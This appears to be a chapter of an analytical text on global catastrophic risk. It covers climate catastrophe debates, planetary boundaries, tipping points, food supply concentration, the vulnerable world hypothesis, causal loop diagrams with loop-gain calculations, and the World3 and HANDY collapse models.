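*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, and gives four reasons for concern. First, climate change contributed to the fall of some past societies and to all five of Earth's mass extinctions. Second, it could set off another catastrophe, such as a war. Third, it could put so many systems under stress that they fail together. Fourth, it could prevent recovery from a separate disaster. The last three reasons describe climate change as a risk factor, and only the first comes close to treating it as a direct cause of extinction.

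Their most striking figure concerns heat. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Under a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070, many of them in states that are already fragile. That is an estimate of exposure, not deaths, and the 30 million show that people can survive such heat if they have water and can import food. (Kemp and colleagues also reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25% of the population, so their use of the term is stricter than the 10% used here.)

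Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (October 2022) that catastrophic climate outcomes deserve study, but denied that researchers neglect them. The two highest-emission scenarios, which they consider implausible, account for about half of the scenario mentions in recent climate impact reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scenario behind the 2 billion figure assumes that in 2100 the world still relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. In a high-end scenario they consider more plausible, the world warms by 2.1°C to 3.5°C by 2100 and loses about 2% to 15% of its GDP. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries.

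They also warn that exaggerated fears can do harm. Forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped bring about forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenario names is a poor way to measure attention to catastrophe, because each emissions scenario covers a range of temperatures. Studies that searched the reports' text for temperatures found too little coverage of high warming relative to its likelihood. They also said that moderate warming could be catastrophic if societies were fragile or responded badly. Overall risk depends on emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, societal fragility and human responses. They calculated that if each of these five layers had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%.

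The arithmetic is correct (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%), but the result holds only if failure in any one layer is enough to cause catastrophe. High emissions alone don't kill 10% of humanity if the climate responds weakly or societies adapt. If catastrophe required all five layers to fail, and they failed independently, the chance would be one in ten billion. The real structure is somewhere between these two cases, and the layers aren't independent. The 1% is also an illustration, so the 5% isn't an estimate of climate risk.

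Since then, the critics' view of emissions has held up fairly well. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3°C to 2.5°C if governments fully meet their pledges. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* goes further, claiming that most worst-case estimates for 2100 are now 3°C or less. That seems too confident, since Burgess and colleagues' own range for a plausible scenario reaches 3.5°C. Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C, compared with a best estimate of 3°C.

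The institute, which campaigns for technological solutions to environmental problems, also points out that deaths per person from extreme weather have fallen at least 25-fold over roughly the past century. This decline is strong evidence that wealth, forecasting and shelter can outweigh a growing hazard. But those protections depend on working governments and infrastructure, so the trend is much less reassuring for a world that has lost them.

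Nobody has settled how likely moderate warming is to combine with war or state failure and cause a global catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which the IPCC hasn't commissioned. Its next assessment of the physical science is due to include a chapter on abrupt changes and unlikely, high-impact events, but the chapter will cover the Earth's response better than society's.

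### Planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries framework covers nine environmental processes, including climate, freshwater and the flow of nutrients from fertiliser. Researchers measure each process with one or two quantities, 13 in all, and estimate how far each quantity can move from its Holocene level before the risk of large-scale damage starts to rise. The Holocene is the relatively stable period of about 11,700 years in which farming and cities developed. Because the danger level is uncertain, researchers set the boundary at the cautious end of the estimated range. A second line further out marks the start of the high-risk zone.

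The latest assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar, Rockström et al., 2026), concludes that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity (species loss and the share of plant growth that people use), nutrient flows, and novel entities such as synthetic chemicals. Land use, freshwater and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Only ozone depletion and airborne particles remain within their global limits. ČT24's *Lidstvo překročilo sedm z devíti mezí bezpečné planety* reports that all seven are at their worst recorded levels.

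Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* gives the concentration of carbon dioxide as 426 parts per million, against a boundary of 350. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, which covered the 2025 edition, puts the high-risk line at 450. Carbon dioxide alone would therefore leave climate change in the middle zone, between the boundary and the high-risk line. The high-risk rating comes from the second climate measure, the extra energy that human activity traps in the atmosphere, which is much further past its boundary.

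The boundary for carbon dioxide, 350 parts per million, marks where researchers think the risk begins to rise. Nothing abrupt happened when concentrations passed it in the late 1980s, and for several processes nobody has shown that a global threshold exists. José Montoya and colleagues (2018) make this objection about biodiversity, arguing that ecosystems deteriorate in many different ways with no single planetary limit. Conditions outside the Holocene range may also harm farming without destroying civilisation.

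The number of planetary boundaries crossed is a poor measure of how quickly environmental damage is getting worse. In 2009, researchers could put numbers on only seven of the nine boundaries and judged that humanity had crossed three. Some of the increase since then comes from measuring the other two for the first time.

Land and sea have absorbed about half of humanity's carbon dioxide emissions since industrialisation. Miljö & Utveckling reports that uptake on land, excluding the direct effects of land-use change, has been roughly flat since about 2000, which may mean that ecosystems are losing their ability to buffer climate change. If drought and fire reduce that uptake, the same emissions will produce more warming.

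### Climate tipping points

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 researchers coordinated from the University of Exeter, estimates the temperatures at which particular parts of the Earth system would shift to a new state. It concludes that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their threshold of about 1.2°C of warming (range 1°C to 1.5°C). The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. The best evidence is the bleaching that affected about 84% of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025, as ČT24 reports. Bleached coral can recover if the water cools soon enough, but at current temperatures another heatwave often arrives before it has recovered.

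The same researchers think that continued deforestation could bring widespread dieback in the Amazon at less than 2°C of warming, and that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, could also collapse below 2°C. These thresholds come from models and evidence of past climates, and most have wide ranges. In some models, one such shift could help trigger others. Some researchers believe the Atlantic circulation is already showing warning signals.

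Passing a tipping point often commits the world to a change that arrives slowly. An ice sheet past its threshold may take centuries or millennia to melt, which would give governments time to move people away from the coast. A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would be faster and would threaten food more directly. The OECD report *Managing Climate Risks, Facing up to Losses and Damages* (2021) estimated that a collapse on top of 2.5°C of warming would eliminate roughly half of the land now suitable for wheat and maize. Even that would not make extinction likely, but it would leave the world with very little spare food if a war or pandemic occurred.

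### Why connection cuts both ways

The harm from these environmental shocks depends partly on three trends that Arnscheidt and colleagues say have raised vulnerability: greater connection, less diversity and dependence on technology that nobody fully understands. They borrow an image of ladders tied together, which is easier to judge with numbers. If each of a hundred separate ladders has a 1% chance of falling in a given year, one falls each year on average, and the chance that all of them fall in the same year is practically zero. If tying them together means that only a once-in-500-years gust can bring them down, each ladder is five times safer, but the chance of losing all of them in a given year rises to 0.2%, or about 18% over a century.

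Tying ladders together reduces the average number that break, but it can also make losing all of them at once more likely. Someone who couldn't make new ladders after losing them all may therefore prefer to leave them apart, even if more break on average. An assessment of existential risk is similar because it is concerned with losses from which humanity couldn't recover.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that connections within and between power grids can both spread a failure and speed recovery. A rise in voltage caused some power plants to disconnect, which pushed the voltage up further and disconnected others. Within seconds, almost the whole peninsula had lost power. Engineers restored supply in less than a day, partly by drawing electricity from France and Morocco. If those neighbouring grids had failed too, the restart would have been much slower. A European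 expert panel later described the blackout as the continent's first known one caused by a cascade of excess voltage, so grid operators had been depending on a system that could fail in a way they had never seen.

Less diversity means that one fault can affect many places even if they aren't connected. By 1970, about 85% of the maize in the United States shared a genetic trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. The trait also made plants susceptible to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop. Seed companies recovered quickly because they still had older varieties without the trait. (Reliance on a few AI models could create a similar shared weakness.)

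### How concentrated the food supply is

Wheat, rice and maize provide about 40% of the calories people eat. Soybeans matter mainly as animal feed and cooking oil. The US Department of Agriculture's estimates for the 2024/25 season imply roughly these shares of world output and exports:

| Crop | Two largest producers | Largest exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | United States 31%, China 24% | United States, over a third |
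| Rice | India 28%, China 27% | India, about 40% |
| Wheat | China 18%, European Union 15% | Russia, about a fifth |
| Soybeans | Brazil 40%, United States 28% | Brazil, over half |

The export shares matter most to countries that can't feed themselves. The United States exports about a fifth of its maize. If its harvest fell by 20% and Americans used as much as before, exports would stop. World production would fall by only about 6%, but importers would lose more than a third of internationally traded maize. Other governments could then make the shortage worse by banning exports.

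The 2012 drought in the United States did less damage than that calculation suggests. The American maize harvest was about 27% below the spring forecast, but exports fell by about half rather than stopping, because high prices led American farmers and fuel producers to use less maize. Brazil had a record harvest and briefly became the largest exporter. Trade absorbed the partial loss of one country's harvest, as the ladder example would lead us to expect for a small shock.

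Crop failures in several large exporting countries at once would be harder to absorb than a failure in one. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than 10% of their production in the same year as close to zero in the present climate, 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. *Climate Endgame* quotes the last two figures but mistakenly says that the four countries account for 87% of the world's maize production. They account for 87% of exports and only about half of production. The estimate also assumes that breeders don't produce more heat-tolerant maize, so the 86% is best treated as the risk without adaptation.

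Colin Khoury and colleagues (2014) found that between 1961 and 2009 the average country came to eat a wider range of crops, but national food supplies became about 36% more similar to one another. As a result, the world as a whole has become more exposed to the failure of a few crops.

### If the machinery behind farming stopped

About half of the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which requires natural gas or coal and large factories to make. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects of a global loss of electrical infrastructure that stops the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Possible causes include a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, a cyberattack or a pandemic that keeps essential workers at home.

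The researchers fitted a statistical model to global data on how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with farm inputs, climate and soil, then used it to predict yields with the farm inputs reduced or removed. In the first year, as farmers ration the remaining stocks, predicted yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, yields fall by 35% to 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers now use fewer industrial inputs.

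These are estimates of crop yields, and the death toll could be much lower or higher than they suggest. The world feeds about a third of its grain to animals, and people could in principle eat much of it instead. But a country without fuel would struggle to move grain to its cities. The model may also understate the early losses because it is based partly on data from low-input farms that already have draught animals and suitable seed, which a mechanised farm would lack in the first season. On the other hand, it excludes food from new cropland and new farmers.

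The study assumes the infrastructure loss and doesn't estimate its probability. Several of its authors have worked with ALLFED, which promotes preparation for such disasters, but ALLFED itself says that a solar storm like the one in 1859 is unlikely to cause a global loss of infrastructure directly. The result is most useful for judging how bad a very large failure could become in different places.

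### When destruction becomes cheap

Technology also affects how many people can cause a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom argues that cities might not have survived the 20th century if anyone could have made one with sand and a kitchen oven.

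He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop people from secretly planning mass killing, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would choose destruction. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

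If 1,000 people could each make such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the annual risk of an attack would be about 0.1%. If a million people could make one, the risk would be about 63%. Halving each person's chance of using it, perhaps by reducing poverty and alienation, would lower that risk only to about 39%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require preventing 99.9% of attempts.

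Cheaper weapons would therefore change how much every other risk factor matters. Inequality and polarisation now cause mostly local violence, but the resentment behind it could cause a global catastrophe if each angry person could do more damage. A state too weak to police its territory would endanger the whole world, and hostility between great powers could prevent them from agreeing on how to control the weapons.

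People with such motives exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, and tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. The attempt failed because the cult used a harmless strain. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway two years later killed 13 people. The case suggests that technical difficulty has provided some protection, but it isn't evidence that this protection will disappear.

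Bostrom considers slowing dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough on its own. His more general remedies are much stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously records them while software and human monitors look for signs of an attack.

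The main objection is that a government with those powers could become a dictatorship that nobody can remove, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and doesn't recommend building the system now. But if states have to build it before anyone finds the dangerous technology, they would take on a definite risk of tyranny to protect against something that may not exist.

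Narrower measures avoid some of these drawbacks. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and better vaccines and ventilation would limit the damage from an engineered disease. Such measures work only if the dangerous technology has a bottleneck that can be controlled or if there is a defence against it. A technology with neither is the hardest case for Bostrom's critics, and nobody knows whether one is possible.

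## Drawing the feedback loops between risk factors

Analysts use causal loop diagrams to show which risk factors make one another worse, which a list of factors doesn't show. Each arrow means that a change in one variable causes a change in another. *Casual Loop Diagrams handbook* (Lawrence, 2024) describes the technique as a way to think through and communicate a mental model of a system. A finished diagram therefore records what the people who drew it believe, and readers have to judge each arrow by the evidence for it.

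### How to draw a causal loop diagram

The analyst first chooses variables that can rise or fall. "Grain reserves" works, but "technology" is too vague because it's unclear what an increase would mean. Single events don't work either. In a factory example from The Systems Thinker (1992), one broken pump is an event, while pump breakdowns throughout the plant are a pattern that can become more or less frequent.

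The next step is to draw an arrow from each variable to every other variable it directly affects. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions, with everything else held constant. If an arrow seems to need both signs, a variable is probably missing. For example, a higher bread price could raise or lower a bakery's revenue, because each loaf earns more but customers buy fewer. Adding "loaves sold" as a separate variable removes the ambiguity.

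To classify a loop, the analyst follows the arrows back to the starting point and counts the minus signs. The loop is amplifying if the count is even, including zero, and stabilising if it is odd, because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change and two reversals cancel out. In a bank run, fear of failure increases withdrawals (+), withdrawals reduce the bank's cash (−), and less cash increases the fear (−). This loop has two minus signs, so it is amplifying. In a wheat market, a higher price leads farmers to plant more (+), more planting increases the harvest (+), and a larger harvest lowers the price (−). This loop has one minus sign, so it is stabilising.

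The analyst then marks any link that is much slower than the others, usually with a double bar across the arrow. Governments can ban wheat exports overnight, but farmers need a season to grow more wheat. The amplifying loop can therefore run for months before the stabilising one begins to work.

Finally, each arrow needs a note on its evidence: the source, the place and period it covers, the size of the effect, and whether the study measured a causal effect or only a correlation. An arrow without evidence can stay in the diagram if the analyst labels it as a guess.

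### Stresses, triggers and crises

The stress-trigger-crisis model in *Global polycrisis* builds on the slow stresses and fast triggers introduced earlier. A system is in crisis while it remains outside its normal range and harms large numbers of people. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the stresses included trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing, and the trigger was the failure of Lehman Brothers.

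According to a footnote in the paper, the Cuban Missile Crisis doesn't count as a crisis under this definition because the feared nuclear war didn't happen. The model would therefore leave out near misses, which are some of the most useful evidence, so anyone assessing existential risk should record them separately.

Crises in different systems can be connected in three ways. They may have a common stress, as when an ageing population puts more demand on hospitals and also shrinks the workforce. One crisis may set off another in a domino effect, as when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted supply chains and contributed to inflation. Or the systems may form a feedback loop, as when an epidemic overwhelms hospitals and leaves them less able to contain it.

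These pathways call for different responses. Stopping the first crisis would prevent a domino effect, but it would do little if the same stress caused both crises. An analyst can't identify the pathway from timing alone, because two crises that begin in the same month could fit any of the three.

### Domino diagrams and feedback diagrams

*Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) explains how to draw two kinds of diagram. One is the domino diagram, a timeline that runs from left to right. The example starts with growing contact between people and animals, which leads to a viral transfer and the COVID-19 pandemic. Supply disruptions and the war in Ukraine then contribute to global inflation, and the diagram continues into a possible future of bank failures and famine. It can't show a feedback loop because no arrow can point backwards in time.

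A feedback diagram has no timeline, and its arrows form loops. In one example, economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders take power. They cut their countries off from world trade, which worsens the turmoil, and they gain more support by blaming foreigners. Other loops add migration, war and weaker climate cooperation.

Lawrence and colleagues advise against showing more than 12 elements at once. They suggest looking first for the most influential element, which has the most outgoing arrows, and the most vulnerable, which has the most incoming ones. The arrows don't show whether an element requires all of its causes or any one of them, so the analyst has to find out before recommending that anyone remove a cause. The counts also depend on how finely the analyst divides the variables. Splitting "unrest" into "strikes" and "riots" could make its causes look more influential even though nothing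 in the world has changed.

### A complete loop: food prices and export bans

In 2007–08 the world price of rice nearly tripled despite a record global harvest. With wheat expensive to import, India restricted exports of ordinary rice in October 2007 to protect its own food supply. Vietnam and other exporters followed. The Philippines, then the largest importer, bought heavily in case supplies ran out. Thai export rice rose from about $330 a tonne in October 2007 to about $900 in April 2008. In Haiti, several people died in riots over food prices, and the Senate dismissed the prime minister.

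The loop behind this has five variables. A higher world price draws rice out of exporting countries and raises prices there (+). Higher domestic prices cause unrest or make governments fear it (+), and governments respond by restricting exports (+). The restrictions leave less rice for sale abroad (−), which raises the world price further (−). The loop has two minus signs, so it is amplifying.

An export ban also closes a second loop. It keeps rice in the country, which lowers the domestic price and reduces the pressure on the government. That loop has one minus sign, so it is stabilising. Each government can calm its own market by passing the shortage on to other countries, which explains why bans are popular even though they make the global crisis worse.

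Giordani, Rocha and Ruta studied this loop in *Food prices and the multiplier effect of export policy* (2011), using monthly data on trade measures in 125 countries from 2008 to 2010. Governments were more likely to restrict exports of a product when restrictions already covered more of the world's trade in it, and large exporters reacted most strongly. A shared shock, such as a drought, could explain part of this pattern. *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, a later version of the research, adds that importers make things worse by cutting their tariffs, which increases demand on the world market.

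Separate evidence supports the link from prices to unrest. Marc Bellemare (2015) found that higher world food prices led to more news reports of food-related unrest between 1990 and 2011. But unrest can lead to an export ban only in a country that exports. Haiti imports most of its rice, so its riots couldn't complete this loop. Egypt exported rice and suspended those exports from April 2008, after people had died in queues for subsidised bread.

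| Link | Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World price → price in exporting countries | + | Expected from trade, but weaker where governments control prices |
| Domestic price → unrest or fear of it | + | Bellemare, 1990–2011, based on news reports |
| Unrest or fear of it → export restrictions | + | Cases such as Egypt, though a government's motive is hard to prove |
| Export restrictions → rice for sale abroad | − | Direct effect of a ban, reduced by smuggling |
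| Rice for sale abroad → world price | − | Giordani and colleagues: 1% more restrictions raised food prices by 1.1% in 2008–10, which covers this link and the one above |

Several things stopped the loop in 2008. In May, Japan signalled that it would release imported rice from its stores, and prices began to fall before it shipped any. Vietnam resumed exports after a good harvest, and by the end of the year Thai rice cost less than $600 a tonne. But some restrictions outlasted the crisis. VoxEU's *Export restrictions and food market instability* reports that in 2010 India still effectively banned exports of wheat and rice.

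The loop started again in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The two countries had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and in March the UN's food price index reached a record of about 160 (the average for 2014–16 is 100). In April the International Food Policy Research Institute estimated that export restrictions covered about 17% of internationally traded calories. India banned wheat exports in May, and wheat futures in Chicago rose by about 6% on the next trading day.

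Stabilising responses again brought prices down. Indonesia lifted a ban on palm oil exports after less than four weeks because storage tanks were filling up and farmers were protesting about low prices. Russia had a record wheat harvest, and a deal signed in July let Ukraine ship nearly 33 million tonnes of food through the Black Sea over the following year. By March 2023 the index had fallen to about 127.

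Governments can also weaken the loop by helping people pay for food instead of restricting trade, as Giordani and colleagues recommend in a summary for VoxEU. This works while there is enough food to buy. The 2008 and 2022 crises ended because somebody had spare stocks or a good harvest. If a nuclear war reduced harvests worldwide for several years, there might be neither, so the end of those crises is weak evidence that the loop would stop then.

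### A diagram of climate change, food and collapse

Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, built a much larger diagram from published research. They screened about 3,000 publications for data-driven studies of how climate change has affected food and, through it, starvation, conflict or emigration since 1990. These three outcomes served as proxies for societal collapse. They kept 41 publications, 20 of them about conflict. Most of the 41 were regional or national studies, mainly from Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

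They drew a separate diagram for each publication, which gave them about 950 variables and 1,150 links. They then merged similar variables ("drought" and "crop disease" both became "environmental risk factors") until they had one diagram with 39 variables and 105 links. Where publications disagreed about a link, the combined diagram followed the majority. Each arrow's thickness shows how many publications support the link, and its colour shows what kind of method those publications used.

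An arrow's thickness shows how often researchers have studied a link, so a thick arrow can represent a small effect. Merging also gave some arrows more support than the original studies provided. If a study linked international food prices directly to conflict, Richards and colleagues routed the link through national prices, access to food and food insecurity. This thickened every arrow on that route, even though the study may not have measured any of those steps.

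None of the 41 publications linked starvation, conflict or emigration to societal collapse, because no contemporary society has collapsed in the way the historical cases did. The last step in the diagram is therefore an assumption. The search also left out studies that focused on the breakdown of institutions. The diagram is static, so it can't show how quickly anything happens or whether an effect suddenly accelerates past a threshold.

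The software counted 32,000 feedback loops in the diagram, which would take one person more than 13 working weeks to check at a minute each. Most loops reuse the same 105 links, so their large number is not extra evidence of danger. The diagram is more useful as an index of the research, since it shows which links have been studied heavily and which have almost no studies behind them.

### How strong a loop is

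Loop gain (g) is the fraction of a change that returns to its starting point after one trip round the loop. Suppose a drought raises the price of rice by 10%, and the export bans that follow raise it by another 5%. The gain is 0.5. The extra 5% leads to more bans, which add 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, and the total approaches 20%. In general:

*final change = initial shock × (1 + g + g² + …) = initial shock ÷ (1 − g)*

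A gain of 0.5 doubles the shock and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

The gain of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Giordani and colleagues estimate that 1% more restrictions raise prices by 1.1%, but this covers only part of the loop. If governments responded to a 1% price rise by extending restrictions by 0.5% (a figure invented for illustration), the gain would be 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and a shock would grow to about 2.2 times its original size.

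Past crises give another way to estimate the gain. Once a loop has settled, g equals the share of the total change that came from feedback. Will Martin and Kym Anderson (2012) estimated that changes in trade policy explained 45% of the rise in the world rice price in 2006–08 and almost 30% of the rise for wheat. If all those policy changes were responses to higher prices, the gains were about 0.45 and 0.3, and trade policy multiplied the original shocks by about 1.8 and 1.4. Feedback of this strength is harmful but much too weak to produce a runaway loop.

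Estimates of how much a feedback loop will amplify a shock become much less reliable as the gain approaches 1. An analyst who puts the gain at 0.5 when it is really 0.55 expects the loop to multiply a shock by 2 when it will multiply it by 2.2. If the estimate is 0.9 and the true value is 0.95, the loop will multiply the shock by 20 instead of the expected 10.

A stabilising loop has a negative gain, and the gains of separate loops that start and end at the same variable add together. If an amplifying loop with a gain of 0.9 and a stabilising loop with a gain of −0.4 both act on the rice price, the combined gain is 0.5 and the shock doubles. An analyst who left out the stabilising loop would expect the shock to grow tenfold.

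Gains can also change during a crisis. Once every exporter has banned exports, no more bans can follow, so the loop weakens. If grain reserves run out, a stabilising loop disappears and the combined gain rises. The formula therefore works best for modest shocks. For larger shocks, analysts need the simulation models in the next section.

### When two systems are coupled

Suppose the food system and the financial system each have a gain of 0.6. If they are separate, a shock of one unit to the food system grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units. Now suppose each unit of disturbance in either system also causes 0.2 units in the other. Every unit then leads to 0.8 units in the next round, and the same shock grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 units across both systems, with about 3.3 in the food system and 1.7 in the financial system.

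If the coupling rises to 0.5, each unit leads to 1.1 units in the next round, and the disturbance grows by 10% a round without limit. Mathematicians write the gains and couplings as a matrix:

| Disturbance caused in the next round | By one unit in food | By one unit in finance |
|---|---|---|
| In food | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| In finance | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1.1, so the whole disturbance eventually grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. The pair of systems is unstable if this eigenvalue exceeds 1, which happens here when the coupling passes 0.4.

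Each system is stable on its own. A food specialist and a banking specialist could each correctly measure a gain of 0.6 in their own system and conclude that it would recover, yet a disturbance would keep growing in the two systems together.

The direction of the coupling also matters. If food shocks affect finance at a strength of 0.5 but financial shocks don't affect food, the result is a domino effect that dies out after a total of about 5.6 units. If a return arrow of the same strength is added, the total grows without limit. An analyst should therefore look hardest for evidence on the arrow that closes the loop.

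These numbers are illustrative, and both systems have to be measured in comparable units, such as the percentage departure from normal. Couplings have rarely been measured. According to *Global polycrisis*, scientific understanding of the mechanisms that link global risks is shallow.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to draw a diagram in which everything causes everything, because almost any two social problems have some connection and each new arrow looks like extra thoroughness. The UK government's 2007 map of the causes of obesity is influential, but critics also cite it as a "horrendogram", a diagram so tangled that the problem looks impossible to solve. Even *Global polycrisis* warns that not every crisis has a significant connection to every other. A good test for an arrow is to ask what would happen differently without it, and to delete it if nobody can say.

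A short, tidy diagram that leaves out stabilising loops can also mislead, by predicting a disaster that wouldn't happen. The feedback diagrams in the guide by Lawrence and colleagues show only amplifying loops, though the guide says that more advanced diagrams include both kinds. *Global polycrisis* names Sri Lanka as a country where economic turmoil and authoritarian nationalism fed each other. But in July 2022, protests over shortages and inflation forced President Gotabaya Rajapaksa to flee the country. Economic turmoil can help such leaders at first and later remove them, which a diagram with only the amplifying loop would miss.

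Some links hold in some places but not others. Rising food prices can cause an export ban in India but not in a country with no food to export. A global diagram that merges the two kinds of country will overstate how many governments can drive the loop. The majority rule used by Richards and colleagues has a similar weakness. If seven studies from one region find that drought increases migration, and three from another find that it traps people who can no longer afford to leave, the merged diagram shows only the increase. Separate diagrams for exporters and importers, or for rich and poor countries, show these differences.

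## Testing the loops with simulation models

A causal loop diagram can show that export bans raise the price of rice and that high prices encourage planting, but not whether the next harvest will arrive before importers run out. To find out, a modeller writes an equation for every arrow and chooses a starting value for every variable. A computer then calculates how much each variable changes over a short step, such as a year, updates them all and repeats the process. The results show which loop dominates at each stage, but only under the modeller's assumptions.

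### World3 and The Limits to Growth

World3 is the system dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome. It treats the world as a single region with five sectors: population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution.

In the book's standard run, industry reinvests part of its output and grows, which uses up resources. The remaining deposits take more equipment to exploit. Extraction needs 5% of industrial capital while at least 60% of the original resources remain, 20% when 40% remain, and 50% when 30% remain. Eventually industry can't replace its machinery as fast as it wears out. Farms depend on industrial inputs, so food production falls too. The population keeps growing for a while because families adjust slowly, and then death rates rise.

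This is overshoot, growth past the level that the environment can sustain. It depends on delays in the effects of scarcity and pollution. If people felt those effects immediately, growth could slow before passing that level. When the modellers doubled the initial stock of resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution then damaged food production and the population still collapsed.

The economist William Nordhaus criticized this approach in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973), focusing on World2, Jay Forrester's simpler forerunner of World3. He objected that Forrester hadn't tested the equations against data, and that the model left out continuing technical progress and people's tendency to find substitutes when prices are high. He also argued that population in World2 grew faster as living standards rose, while evidence from rich countries suggested that its growth slows.

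Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken relationships that hold when everything else is constant and compared them with data from countries that differ in many ways. This is a fair answer on population, but it doesn't address the model's lack of technical progress. Meadows and her co-authors could point to World3 runs with better technology, in which the improvements cost money and take time to work. So the dispute is largely about whether technology improves fast enough to offset the delays.

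The data haven't settled which scenario the world is following. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted the historical record best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios, including one with doubled resources that Turner hadn't tested. That scenario and one with rapid technical progress fitted best. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse. The differences in fit were rarely large, because the scenarios follow similar paths until about 2020.

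Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer search to find the World3 parameter values that best matched the data. According to *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, a commentary on the study, the search varied 35 parameters to fit eight data series. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, starting in the coming decade, though most variables peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run.

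With that many adjustable parameters, a good fit to decades of growth is weak evidence about a decline that hasn't happened yet. In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) also note that analysts can't easily check World3's assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution against available data. Those two sectors cause the collapses. The recalibrated forecast at least gives a date early enough for us to see whether it fails.

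### HANDY and the role of inequality

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, built a far smaller model with four variables: commoners, elites, nature and accumulated wealth. Only commoners work. The equations for nature and wealth are:

*change in nature = γ × nature × (λ − nature) − δ × commoners × nature*

*change in wealth = δ × commoners × nature − consumption by both classes*

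Here γ sets how fast nature regrows, λ is its maximum size, and δ is how heavily each worker exploits it. Each elite person consumes κ times as much as a commoner. When wealth runs low, everyone's consumption falls in proportion, and people die faster once their consumption drops below subsistence.

Without elites, the outcome depends on δ. At the best value, the population settles at about 75,000. At 2.5 times that value, it overshoots, oscillates and settles at a lower level. At four times, it repeatedly crashes and recovers, and at 5.5 times it dies out. Stored wealth makes the overshoot worse because the population can keep growing after natural resources have begun to decline.

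Motesharrei and colleagues then repeated the run with the best depletion rate (δ), but added an elite with a starting population of 0.001 and set κ to 100, so each member of the elite consumes 100 times as much as a commoner. The two runs look almost the same for 500 years. Then the elites consume so much that the commoners starve, and the elites die out after them, although nature recovers.

The standard objection is that the equations guarantee this result. Both classes have a birth rate of 3% a year, and death rates range from 1% for the well fed to 7% in a complete famine. The commoner population stops growing when scarcity raises its death rate to 3%, which happens when each commoner gets two-thirds of subsistence. Each elite person still gets 67 times subsistence at that point, so the elite population keeps growing by 2% a year. After 500 years there are about 20 elites, who consume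 as much as 2,000 commoners. After 700 years there would be about 1,000, who would need more than the whole society can produce.

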